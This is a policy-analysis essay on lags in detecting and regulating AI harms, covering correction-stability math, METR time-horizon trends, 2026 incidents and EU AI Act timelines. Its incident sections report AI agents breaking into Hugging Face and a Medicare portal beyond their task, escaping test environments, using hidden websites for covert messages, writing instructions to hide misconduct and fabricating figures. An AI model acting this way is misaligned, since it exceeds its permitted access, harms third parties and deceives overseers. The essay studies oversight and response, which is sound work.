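The growth factor describes what happens before the first response. An authority that keeps correcting a growing harm faces a second limit. Suppose the harm grows at the rate $g = \ln 2/T$ and the authority removes it in proportion to its level one total lag ago, with strength $b$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g\,x(t) - b\,x(t-\tau)$$

Without growth, an authority can manage any lag by making its correction gentle enough to keep $b\tau$ below $\pi/2$. With growth, it can't manage every lag this way, because the correction must also outpace the growth. If $b$ is smaller than $g$, the harm keeps growing however smoothly the authority acts.

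The upper limit comes from looking for a swing of constant size, $x = e^{i\omega t}$, as Itkin does for the case without growth. The real and imaginary parts require

$$b\cos\omega\tau = g, \qquad b\sin\omega\tau = \omega$$

With $\theta = \omega\tau$, these become

$$\frac{\tan\theta}{\theta} = \frac{1}{g\tau}, \qquad b\tau = \frac{\theta}{\sin\theta}$$

For $\theta$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, the ratio $\tan\theta/\theta$ is always greater than 1, so a solution in that range exists only if $g\tau < 1$. As $g\tau$ rises from 0 to 1, $\theta$ falls from $\pi/2$ to 0 and the upper limit on $b\tau$ falls from $\pi/2$ to 1. Meanwhile the lower limit, $b\tau > g\tau$, rises from 0 to 1. The two limits meet at $g\tau = 1$, and beyond that point no strength of correction works. The longest lag that this kind of correction can tolerate is therefore

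$$\tau = \frac{1}{g} = \frac{T}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,T$$

This is about 4.2 months for a doubling time of 89 days, 5.8 months for four months and 10.1 months for seven months.

The range of workable corrections becomes narrow well before the lag reaches its limit. With a four-month doubling time and a three-month lag, the authority has to remove the harm at a rate between 17 and 42 percent a month. With a five-month lag, the range shrinks to 17 to 21 percent. An authority would miss that range unless it knew its own effectiveness very precisely. A weaker correction would let the harm grow, and a stronger one would produce growing swings.

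A fast partial response lets a slower authority tolerate a longer lag. If developers can remove part of the harm almost at once, at a rate $a$, the authority faces net growth of only $g - a$ and can tolerate a lag of up to $1/(g-a)$. With a four-month doubling time, prompt fixes that remove 10 percent a month would raise the limit from 5.8 months to about 13.6.

The limit applies to an authority that keeps removing harm while the cause of the growth continues. A ban that ended the growth would still work after a longer lag, but the harm would have multiplied by $2^{\tau/T}$ in the meantime. The limit also doesn't apply to Itkin's population, because the advantage of breaking the rule and the expected punishment cancel at the balance point, leaving no growth there. The 1.44 figure matters most for harms that spread in proportion to their current size and that regulators try to contain without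 stopping the activity behind them.

### Acting on a forecast

An overseer who knows that her reading is old can try to work out the present level. The same limit applies if she only multiplies the old reading by the growth factor and responds to the result, because her correction is still proportional to the old reading, with a larger $b$.

She also has to subtract the effect of the measures that have come into force since the reading. If $m(s)$ is the rate at which measures remove harm at time $s$, the present level is

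$$x(t) = 2^{\tau/T}\,x(t-\tau) - \int_{t-\tau}^{t} 2^{(t-s)/T}\,m(s)\,ds$$

The factor inside the integral accounts for the growth prevented by removing each unit of harm early. To decide today on a measure that will take effect later, the overseer applies the formula to that later date. The only other measures in force by then will be ones that someone has already decided on, so she can in principle know them all. She counts these measures as a beer game player counts orders in the pipeline, but also accounts for growth. If the forecast is exact, the correction is based on the true level of harm, and any $b$ greater than $g$ makes the harm shrink, however long the lag.

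A cruder response uses the trend without a full forecast. Suppose the authority also reacts, with weight $c$, to how fast its old reading was rising:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = g\,x(t) - b\,x(t-\tau) - c\,\frac{dx}{dt}(t-\tau)$$

For slow changes, $x(t-\tau)$ is roughly $x - \tau\,dx/dt$, which turns the equation into

$$(1 + c - b\tau)\,\frac{dx}{dt} = (g-b)\,x$$

The harm shrinks only if $1 + c$ is greater than $b\tau$, and $b$ has to exceed $g$, so $c$ must be greater than $g\tau - 1$. But $c$ also has to stay below 1. Otherwise a sudden change in the growth rate returns after each lag, at least as large as before and with the opposite sign. Both conditions can hold only if $\tau$ is less than $2/g$, or about 2.9 doubling times. Using the trend can therefore double the tolerable lag, but it makes the authority more sensitive to noise.

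Both methods depend on an accurate estimate of growth. An overseer who expects a doubling time of seven months will forecast an 11-fold rise over two years. If the true figure is four months, the rise is 64-fold, and an alarm set by her forecast brings a response when the harm is about six times the danger level. If she expects four months and the true figure is seven, she will impose restrictions suited to a harm six times larger than the one that arrives. To keep a 24-month forecast within a factor of two when the true doubling time is four months, her estimate has to lie between about 3.4 and 4.8 months. METR's interval for the trend since 2023 is wider than that. Over a three-month lag, mistaking four months for seven would put the forecast off by only about 25 percent, so forecasting helps most when combined with a short lag.

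### From longer tasks to more harm

METR measures the length of software tasks, so its results don't show that AI harm doubles every four months. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that these tasks are very different from ordinary work. A computer program scores the answers, the model rarely has to use resources sparingly or deal with other agents, and few tasks carry a severe penalty for mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, adds that succeeding half the time is a low bar. The horizon at 80 percent success is much shorter but has grown at a similar rate, so this objection affects the length of the horizon more than its doubling time.

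How harm depends on the horizon is unknown. If harm rose in proportion to the square root of the horizon, it would double every eight months instead of every four, and would grow by a factor of 8 over 24 months instead of 64. It could also rise faster than the horizon if longer tasks made new kinds of crime possible. The number of users and the quality of safeguards can raise or lower the result.

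The transfer works better when the danger is itself a capability, because the horizon may then be the right quantity to watch. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous once it can carry out harmful projects that take a person 160 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months and the lag is 12 months, the alarm has to go off when the horizon reaches 20 hours. With a lag of 24 months, it has to go off at 2.5 hours, a level GPT-5 had already passed in METR's January table with 214 minutes (about 3.6 hours). But this alarm is reliable only if progress on METR's tasks tracks progress on the harmful ones.

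Even within METR's tasks, the same proportional increase in time horizon doesn't always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and estimated how a task's difficulty for an AI depends on how long it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but part of the early growth was in the range where longer tasks were hardly more difficult.

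Whether progress looks exponential also depends on the unit. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found a clear acceleration around 2024, when developers released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Since then the best score has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year, about 14 or 15. A constant rise in the index is compatible with a doubling horizon, as the model that Nguyen and Fithian use as their baseline shows:

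$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance that an AI completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $\alpha$ is the AI's ability, and $\beta$ describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At $p = 0.5$ the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If ability rises by the same number of points each year, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The same progress is therefore linear in ability and exponential in the horizon, and neither is a measure of victims or losses. The growth factor is meaningful only for a quantity where doubling the amount doubles the harm.

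More recent evidence is mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. The assessment, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, estimates that scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the horizon's growth sped up by the same ratio, a four-month doubling time would fall to about two months, and the longest tolerable lag for proportional correction would fall from 5.8 months to three. Outsiders can check only part of the assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

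By contrast, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks AI completes inside OpenAI, at 80 percent success, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. METR's newer tests add some evidence that AI does better at some kinds of work than others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's account of the update reports that METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A harm that depends on judgement may therefore grow more slowly than one that depends on code.

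These doubts also apply to the condition in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that the interval between consequential changes in AI systems is shorter than the time needed to respond. If each consequential change were a doubling, the condition would mean that the lag exceeds the doubling time ($\tau > T$), or equivalently that the growth factor is above 2. A lag between 1 and 1.44 doubling times meets this condition but is still below the stability limit, so a well-chosen correction can still work.

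The October 2026 paper concedes that the condition alone does not establish a widening gap between capability and control. It defines that gap as

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

where the two terms stand for what AI systems can do and for the capacity to prevent harm from them. The gap widens only if the first grows faster than the second, and nobody has a common scale for measuring both. Nor is a widening gap always dangerous, because safeguards may have margin to spare, while a constant gap may already be unsafe. The paper recommends assessing each way a system could fail separately, since a total score could hide one weak safeguard behind improvements elsewhere. For the growth factor, this means a separate lag and doubling time for each harm. A fraud that doubles every four months and a bias that isn't growing at all need different alarms, even if the same model causes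 both.

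## Why harms from AI are noticed late

Even a well-chosen alarm threshold is useless if nobody takes measurements, and for many AI harms nobody does for weeks, months or years. A developer may release a model without knowing what it can do. The model may cause harm that nobody notices, or that people notice but don't trace to AI. Sometimes the developer knows about the harm, but the victims and the government do not. Gradual harms may show up only in statistics. Records of several incidents in 2026 are detailed enough to measure parts of the perception lag.

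### What tests miss

A pre-release test reveals a dangerous capability only if the test is hard enough. Once a model completes nearly every task in a suite, its score shows only that its ability is near or above the top of the scale. METR's suite has reached this limit for the longest time horizons. Having few long tasks makes the problem worse. If a suite had only five long tasks, a model that completed them all could still have a true success rate of just 55 percent on such tasks, because a model with that rate would complete all five about 5 percent of the time ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$), the usual threshold for ruling out chance. It could also be able to do tasks ten times as long.

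Adding harder tasks keeps a test suite useful only for a while. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, making the longest tasks four times as long adds eight months. Someone also has to measure how long the new tasks take people, and a single attempt at a 160-hour task takes a skilled person four working weeks.

Rare behaviour is a separate problem. If a model does something dangerous with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ test runs is

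$$1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}$$

If a behaviour occurs once in a million runs, 10,000 tests have about a 1 percent chance of showing it, while a billion runs would produce about a thousand cases. The one-in-a-million rate is an illustration, but a billion runs is realistic. OpenAI had to search billions of runs when it looked for past misconduct by its agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser), according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

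Tests of AI systems shorten the perception lag only if someone reads and understands the results, and sometimes the tests themselves cause harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, while trying to solve an internal evaluation of their hacking skills. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the agents' safeguards for the test. In the weeks before the breach, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several cases in which models exploited security flaws and got out of their test environments, according to the company's own technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises.

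Trials with people are slower still. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial, run between June and August 2025, of whether AI models helped novices with laboratory work. The trial found no significant difference in how many novices completed the core tasks, and the result was published in February 2026. If the models' usefulness in the laboratory had grown as fast as METR's time horizons, doubling every four months, it would have increased nearly threefold between the end of the trial and publication, but the trial cannot show whether it did. Slow studies are therefore better at confirming a danger than at ruling one out, because a finding that models give substantial help would probably still hold for their successors, whereas a finding that they give little help goes out of date as models improve.

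### Harms that nobody observes

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without a password. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of the program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

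Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, did not notice the intrusion. No patient had lost money or privacy, so nobody had a reason to complain. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

Agents also left traces in places that hardly anyone checks. Reuters reviewed the work of six independent investigators or groups, who found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites as improvised message boards (*OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, The Standard). One was a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008. The investigators had no access to OpenAI's records and used methods such as matching identical strings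 of data across sites. One of them, Andrew Yoon of the Californian non-profit CivAI, counted 18 sites and thought it almost certain that more activity remained unknown. Reuters could not verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to put the number above ten.

The AI oversight lab Transluce searched thousands of public requests to a web security service. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* reports that the lab found signs of AI agents' activity from as early as 6 March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face attack. Several of the attempts it identified had failed. In late May, for example, agents trying to get a photograph from a university's digital library probed for security weaknesses seven times, apparently without success. Failed attempts are useful evidence of what agents will try, but because they do little harm, site owners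 have even less reason to look for them than for successful ones.

A model's output can hide the problem. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes an incident in which several instances of a model in training wrote instructions into their summaries to hide mistakes or misconduct from the user. It also describes a model that failed to find earnings figures for a California county, made some up and presented them as data from the source it had been asked to use. Readers have little reason to check a plausible number, so this kind of harm may never be recorded.

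*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the Australian Medicare intrusion while reviewing old training runs after the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face, an American company, had not suffered and noticed that unrelated break-in, the lag in Australia might have been far longer.

### Damage with an unknown cause

Hugging Face was luckier, or had better monitoring. An AI model found signals in its security records that together suggested an intrusion. The company then gave a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions to other AI models, which reconstructed the sequence of events. The commercial models it tried first were of little use because their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026), Hugging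 Face switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. It suspected either a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or a freely downloadable model without restrictions, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026). OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. A regulator acting on Hugging Face's suspicions in those four days would have looked for a criminal or sought tighter controls on downloadable models, and neither would have stopped a developer's test from getting out of control.

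The extent and cause of the intrusion remained unclear after the responsible company was named. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also used logins they found online to enter four other services, MyJoyOnline reports. The company first treated the episode mainly as a security incident, but by 25 September it attributed the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", in a statement that MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* quotes. "Misaligned" here means that the models pursued their task in ways their developer did not intend. The first explanation calls for isolating the test better, and the second for changing how OpenAI trains its models. The perception lag for the training problem therefore lasted more than two months after OpenAI had identified the source of the intrusion.

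Most victims will find it harder to identify the cause than Hugging Face did. Hugging Face had detailed logs and expert staff, and the attacker's speed showed that it was an AI. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent email usually has only the email, and a model can write one that looks as if a person wrote it. The police record the fraud, but their statistics don't show that AI was involved.

### When only the developer knows

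The documents that Information Age used give an almost day-by-day timeline of the Medicare case. The intrusion took place early on 19 June, Australian time.

- By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had recorded it internally.
- On 10 September, after another 29 days, OpenAI emailed Services Australia. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's security staff found it in a daily check of the inbox.
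- On 15 September they confirmed that the weakness was real.
- It took nine days from the email for the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials to hear of the incident.

OpenAI knew about the intrusion for roughly a third of the time between the intrusion and the notice. That period is usually given as 84 days, counting from 18 June, the date of the intrusion in the United States. By Australian dates it is 83 days.

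These dates give more than one perception lag, because the organisations involved could respond in different ways. OpenAI could start restraining its agents once it had recorded the incident, 54 days after the event. Services Australia could not repair a weakness it did not know about, and it took 88 days to confirm that one existed. Anyone else who had found the same weakness could have exploited it in the meantime. Anyone quoting a perception lag therefore needs to specify who recognised the harm and what they could do about it.

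A company that discovers an incident has an obvious reason to delay notice, since it wants to know what happened before it alarms anyone. A hasty warning may be wrong, and an agency that receives many false warnings will stop reading them. But the recipient can often investigate better than the sender because it has the server involved. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, conceded at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the company had learnt it is "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI had already written in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better.

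Self-interest, like caution, gives companies a reason to delay disclosure. Disclosure brings them bad publicity at once, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The Standard reported that OpenAI kept its agents' use of outside message boards quiet for months and did not explain why. Outsiders cannot tell from the length of a delay whether the company was still investigating or hoping to avoid disclosure.

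Publishing in batches adds another delay. In mid-September OpenAI described six incidents of unexpected model behaviour, some of which it had found on 25 May. Financial Express reports that OpenAI had planned to collect several cases before publishing, but then decided to report them sooner, even if it had not fully fixed the behaviour. If a company finds incidents at a steady rate and publishes twice a year, the average delay before publication is three months. A danger that doubles every four months grows by about 70 percent in that time.

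### The incidents in dates

The other incidents in the table below have less complete records. In June, OpenAI's agents also accessed a New South Wales government website and old bushfire data that was not public. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Reviewing Its Agents' Activity Costs Over $500,000 a Day* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian's reporting, OpenAI found this on 29 September and told the state after a 48-hour review. The Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured security tests going back to April. In September, Google confirmed a breach from May. Where only the date of disclosure is public, the table gives it as the latest possible date for discovery and notice.

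| Incident in 2026 | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents on a New South Wales website | June | 29 September | about 1 October | 2 October |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | by 16 July; traced to OpenAI on 20 July | the victim found it | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
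| Anthropic's security tests | from April | by 30 July | by 30 July | 30 July |
| Google | May | by September | by September | September |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack within five days of its start. In the other cases, about three months or more passed between the earliest event and publication. Hugging Face was probably faster mainly because it was watching its own systems for intruders and did not need anyone to tell it about the attack.

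The two Australian cases show that notification can get faster while discovery gets slower. OpenAI took 29 days to pass on what it knew about Medicare but only about two days in New South Wales. However, it took at least 91 days to discover the New South Wales access, compared with at most 55 for Medicare, because it had so many records to search. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner", but such a promise covers only the time after the company has found something.

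The table also makes the perception lag look shorter than it is, because it contains only incidents that someone has found. By 6 October, 110 days had passed since the Medicare intrusion, so no incident from that day could yet show a longer lag. The effect can be large. Suppose incidents take an average time $\mu$ to surface, with the same chance of discovery on every day. After a time $T$,

$$\text{share found} = 1-e^{-T/\mu}, \qquad \text{average lag of those found} = \mu-\frac{T}{e^{T/\mu}-1}$$

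If incidents took a year on average to be discovered, about 26 percent would surface within 110 days, and the average lag among those would be only 52 days. Someone who studied only the known cases would think that discovery was seven times as fast as it was. The one-year average is an assumption, and nobody can yet estimate the real figure, but any average that leaves many cases undiscovered will make the table understate the lag.

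Many cases probably remain undiscovered. *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*, in The News International, reports that OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations by 25 September and more than 100 by early October, and expected to find more. Its staff were using AI to help them work backwards month by month through 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Pearlman reports that the review goes back to November 2025. If OpenAI found an incident from that month in October 2026, the lag would be about 11 months, far longer than any in the table.

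The search also affects which companies appear in the table. A company that never reviews its old records will have few incidents to disclose, no matter how its agents behave. OpenAI's prominence may partly reflect how hard it and outside investigators have looked since July, so the table does not reliably rank companies by safety.

### Slow harms in the job statistics

The loss of opportunities for young workers does not happen at a definite time that a log might record, as a break-in does. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) looked for it in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford University study that used payroll records from ADP to compare workers of different ages in jobs more or less exposed to AI. They found that since generative AI began to spread in late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs, such as software development, had fallen by 13 percent relative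 to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs had not seen a similar decline. An August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, put the gap for young workers at 19 percent.

The original study appeared in August 2025, nearly three years after the change it describes began. This delay was longer than for the break-ins, even though payroll records are available sooner and in more detail than most employment data. Critics also doubt that AI caused most of the decline. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and rising interest rates then made them cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared. *The Capability Overhang* (2026), a Global Governance Institute commentary with no original data, argues that companies often blame AI for layoffs that are really ordinary cost-cutting or a correction of earlier over-hiring.

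The Stanford researchers compared workers within the same firm, so a shock that hits the whole firm equally cannot explain their result, but one that falls mainly on its junior programmers could. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in 11 exposed occupations. Its data end in 2024, so they cover earlier chatbots and provide little evidence about agents. They also cover people who had jobs, whereas the Stanford result could come from people whom firms never hired. On balance, the decline among young workers looks real, but how much of it comes from AI is uncertain.

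According to the same commentary, the more immediate danger is a freeze on entry-level hiring, as firms give AI the drafting, research and basic coding that juniors used to do. A freeze is harder to see than layoffs because nobody is dismissed and no firm announces anything. An applicant who gets no reply cannot tell whether the reason was AI, the economy or a better candidate.

Even a perfectly measured cause would take time to emerge from noisy data. Suppose a gap in employment opens by $\delta$ percentage points a month, and each monthly estimate has an independent error of typical size $\sigma$. Fitting a straight line to $n$ months of data gives a slope with a standard error of about $\sigma\sqrt{12}/n^{3/2}$. To have an even chance of finding a slope twice as large as its standard error, the usual test for a real trend, an analyst needs about

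$$n \approx 3.6\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^{2/3} \text{ months}$$

If a survey has an error of 3 points and a gap widens by half a point a month, detecting the gap takes 12 months. If the gap widens half as fast, it takes 19 months. Halving the survey's error would bring that back to 12. These figures assume that the analyst knows which group of workers to look at. In practice, researchers have to find the group first, and someone who searches hundreds of groups will find a few alarming trends by chance, so each trend needs stronger evidence.

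### Changes within jobs

Even good employment figures may not show the start of the change. In the warehouse that Liu describes, robots take over some tasks but the workers keep their jobs. The same can happen in offices, where a junior lawyer who used to write first drafts and now checks a model's drafts still counts as a junior lawyer. The first signs may be lower wages, shorter hours or closer control of the pace of work, all of which have many other causes.

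The standard statistic for factory automation, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, was 177 worldwide in 2024. It does not show whether the robots run on general AI models, which tasks they took over, or how work changed afterwards. Liu adds that the companies controlling the technology are often far removed from the places where its effects appear. A developer who knows what a model can do may not know what happens in a warehouse that uses it, and the warehouse manager sees the workers at only one of the thousands of sites running the same model.

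The observational, institutional and distributive lags that Liu distinguishes do not always follow one another in order. Workers can wait a long time for support even when everyone can see what is happening, and an institution may have good data but no power over the companies concerned. Liu proposes measures for each lag:

| Lag | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Observational | How often companies report, how long a report takes to arrive, and what share of deployments the reports cover |
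| Institutional | Time from a verified signal to a regulatory review, retraining, action on competition or another relevant step |
| Distributive | Time from measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment to the arrival of support |

To produce the data, he would require large users, installers and platform operators in the most affected sectors to file regular reports in a common format. Each report would identify the system and model version, the companies responsible and the site. It would also give the system's operating hours, the kinds of task affected, important changes in how people work and overall workforce figures. In his warehouse example, the operator would also record how many hours workers spend on each kind of task, so a fall in those hours could show up well before a fall in jobs.

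The paper proposes ways to measure how slowly governments respond, but it contains no measured lags. Liu wants outsiders to verify companies' reports because companies would have reasons to describe their systems in ways that attract little attention. His most useful measure may be the share of deployments covered. If reports arrive within a month but cover only a tenth of deployments, the recorded lag is at most a month, and no lag is recorded for the other nine-tenths. OpenAI's notices have the same gap, because the number of organisations it has told is public but the number its agents affected is unknown.

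## How long rules take to arrive and take effect

When the response to a harm is a new law, the response lag usually lasts years. Lawyers call this the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, made the term familiar in a book he co-edited, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). He writes that many laws assume a technology will stay roughly as it was when legislators wrote them, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. Liu treats governance lag in robotics as a special case of the same problem.

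### The stages of the response lag

A new law goes through six stages before it reliably changes what anyone deploys. The table gives the dates for the European Union's AI Act, the most far-reaching AI law so far.

| Stage | Ends when | EU AI Act | Months (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | someone formally proposes a law | February 2020 to April 2021 | 14 |
| Drafting | negotiators agree on a text | April 2021 to December 2023 | 32 |
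| Adoption | the law enters into force | December 2023 to August 2024 | 8 |
| Transition period | duties begin to apply | from August 2024 to dates between February 2025 and August 2028 | 6 to 48 |
| Technical standards | companies have standards to follow | due in April 2025, but late | overlaps with the transition |
| First enforcement | an authority uses its powers | August 2026, for general-purpose models | 12 after the duties began |

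Most of these stages follow one another, so their lengths add up. Standards bodies can work during the transition period, however, so only the longer of those two stages counts:

$$\tau_r = \tau_{\text{agenda}}+\tau_{\text{drafting}}+\tau_{\text{adoption}}+\max(\tau_{\text{transition}},\,\tau_{\text{standards}})+\tau_{\text{enforcement}}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{standards}}$ runs from the law's entry into force until companies can use the standards. Shortening the transition period does little to reduce the lag if the standards arrive after that period ends. The sum overestimates the lag for companies that comply before anyone checks.

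### The AI Act and ChatGPT

The European Commission set out its plans in a white paper in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by intended use. It would ban a few uses and put heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applications. It had no separate rules for a model that people could use for almost anything, an example of Marchant's first fault.

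OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months into the negotiations on the EU AI Act. In June 2023, the European Parliament added duties for the models behind such products. France, Germany and Italy still resisted binding rules for these models in November, and negotiators agreed on a text in December. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, just over 39 months after the proposal.

The Centre for Future Generations, in *The closing window for AI governance*, uses the EU AI Act as its example of rules that take years while the technology changes in months. But the Act was already being negotiated when ChatGPT was released, which saved time. Its duties for general-purpose models applied in August 2025, 32 months after the release. If the Commission had first proposed the law on the day of the release and the process had moved at the same pace, those duties would have taken 51 months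 to apply.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the steps in which the Act's duties came into effect. Developers of general-purpose models had duties for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

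Exemptions for older products lengthen the lag. General-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. This probably matters little, because developers will have replaced most of them by then. For most high-risk systems, the exemption has no end date. A provider can keep selling new units of a system that was on the market before the deadline, as long as its design does not change significantly. The number of exempt systems in use therefore falls only as owners replace them with newer designs. The exemption also gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid redesigns afterwards.

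### Why the high-risk duties slipped

The original text of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113*, applied the high-risk duties from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028. A harm that doubled every four months would grow 16-fold in 16 months, but nobody has shown that the harms these duties address, such as biased hiring, grow nearly that fast.

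The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late standards and late national authorities. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Many member states also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, according to Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of the companies that would check whether AI systems comply (Euronews, *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025). She explains that nobody can approve those companies until the authorities exist.

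Companies could have complied with the law without the standards, because following a standard only creates a presumption of compliance. But they would have had to guess what the law required in practice, and some would have paid for changes that the standards later made unnecessary.

The Commission first proposed a more flexible timetable. The duties would have applied six or 12 months after it confirmed that standards or other tools were ready, and no later than the dates now in the law (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Legislators chose fixed dates instead. These are easier to plan for, but the duties will no longer start sooner if the standards are ready early. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not carry out a separate impact assessment, which could have compared this saving with the harm that might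 occur before the duties apply.

Postponing the rules took much less time than writing them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that the Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 and Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, about eight months after it was proposed and six days before the first of the old deadlines. Agreeing on later dates is easier than agreeing on new duties, and the approaching deadline put pressure on everyone, although the Centre for Future Generations had expected the Act to be difficult to amend.

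A new ban in the same regulation took even less time. It covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban was not in the Commission's proposal, but member states and Parliament added it to their negotiating positions in March 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images around the new year. It applies from 2 December 2026, about nine months after they added it.

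Drafting and adoption can therefore be quick when the harm is plain, almost nobody defends it and companies can comply without waiting for standards. The slow stage in this case was getting the problem onto the policy agenda. DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude pictures from photographs of women, caused a public outcry in June 2019, more than seven years before the ban applied.

### The first use of the new powers

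The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its new powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. Some requests concerned the security of models, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings.

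OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three weeks before these powers began. By mid-October, the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other firms (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Euronews covered the investigation under the headline *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers a model that its developer is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who says the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. If the courts reject this reading, legislators may have to draft new rules for this kind of harm. A formal investigation may end the institutional lag Liu describes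 without ending the response lag.

### Faster laws in American states

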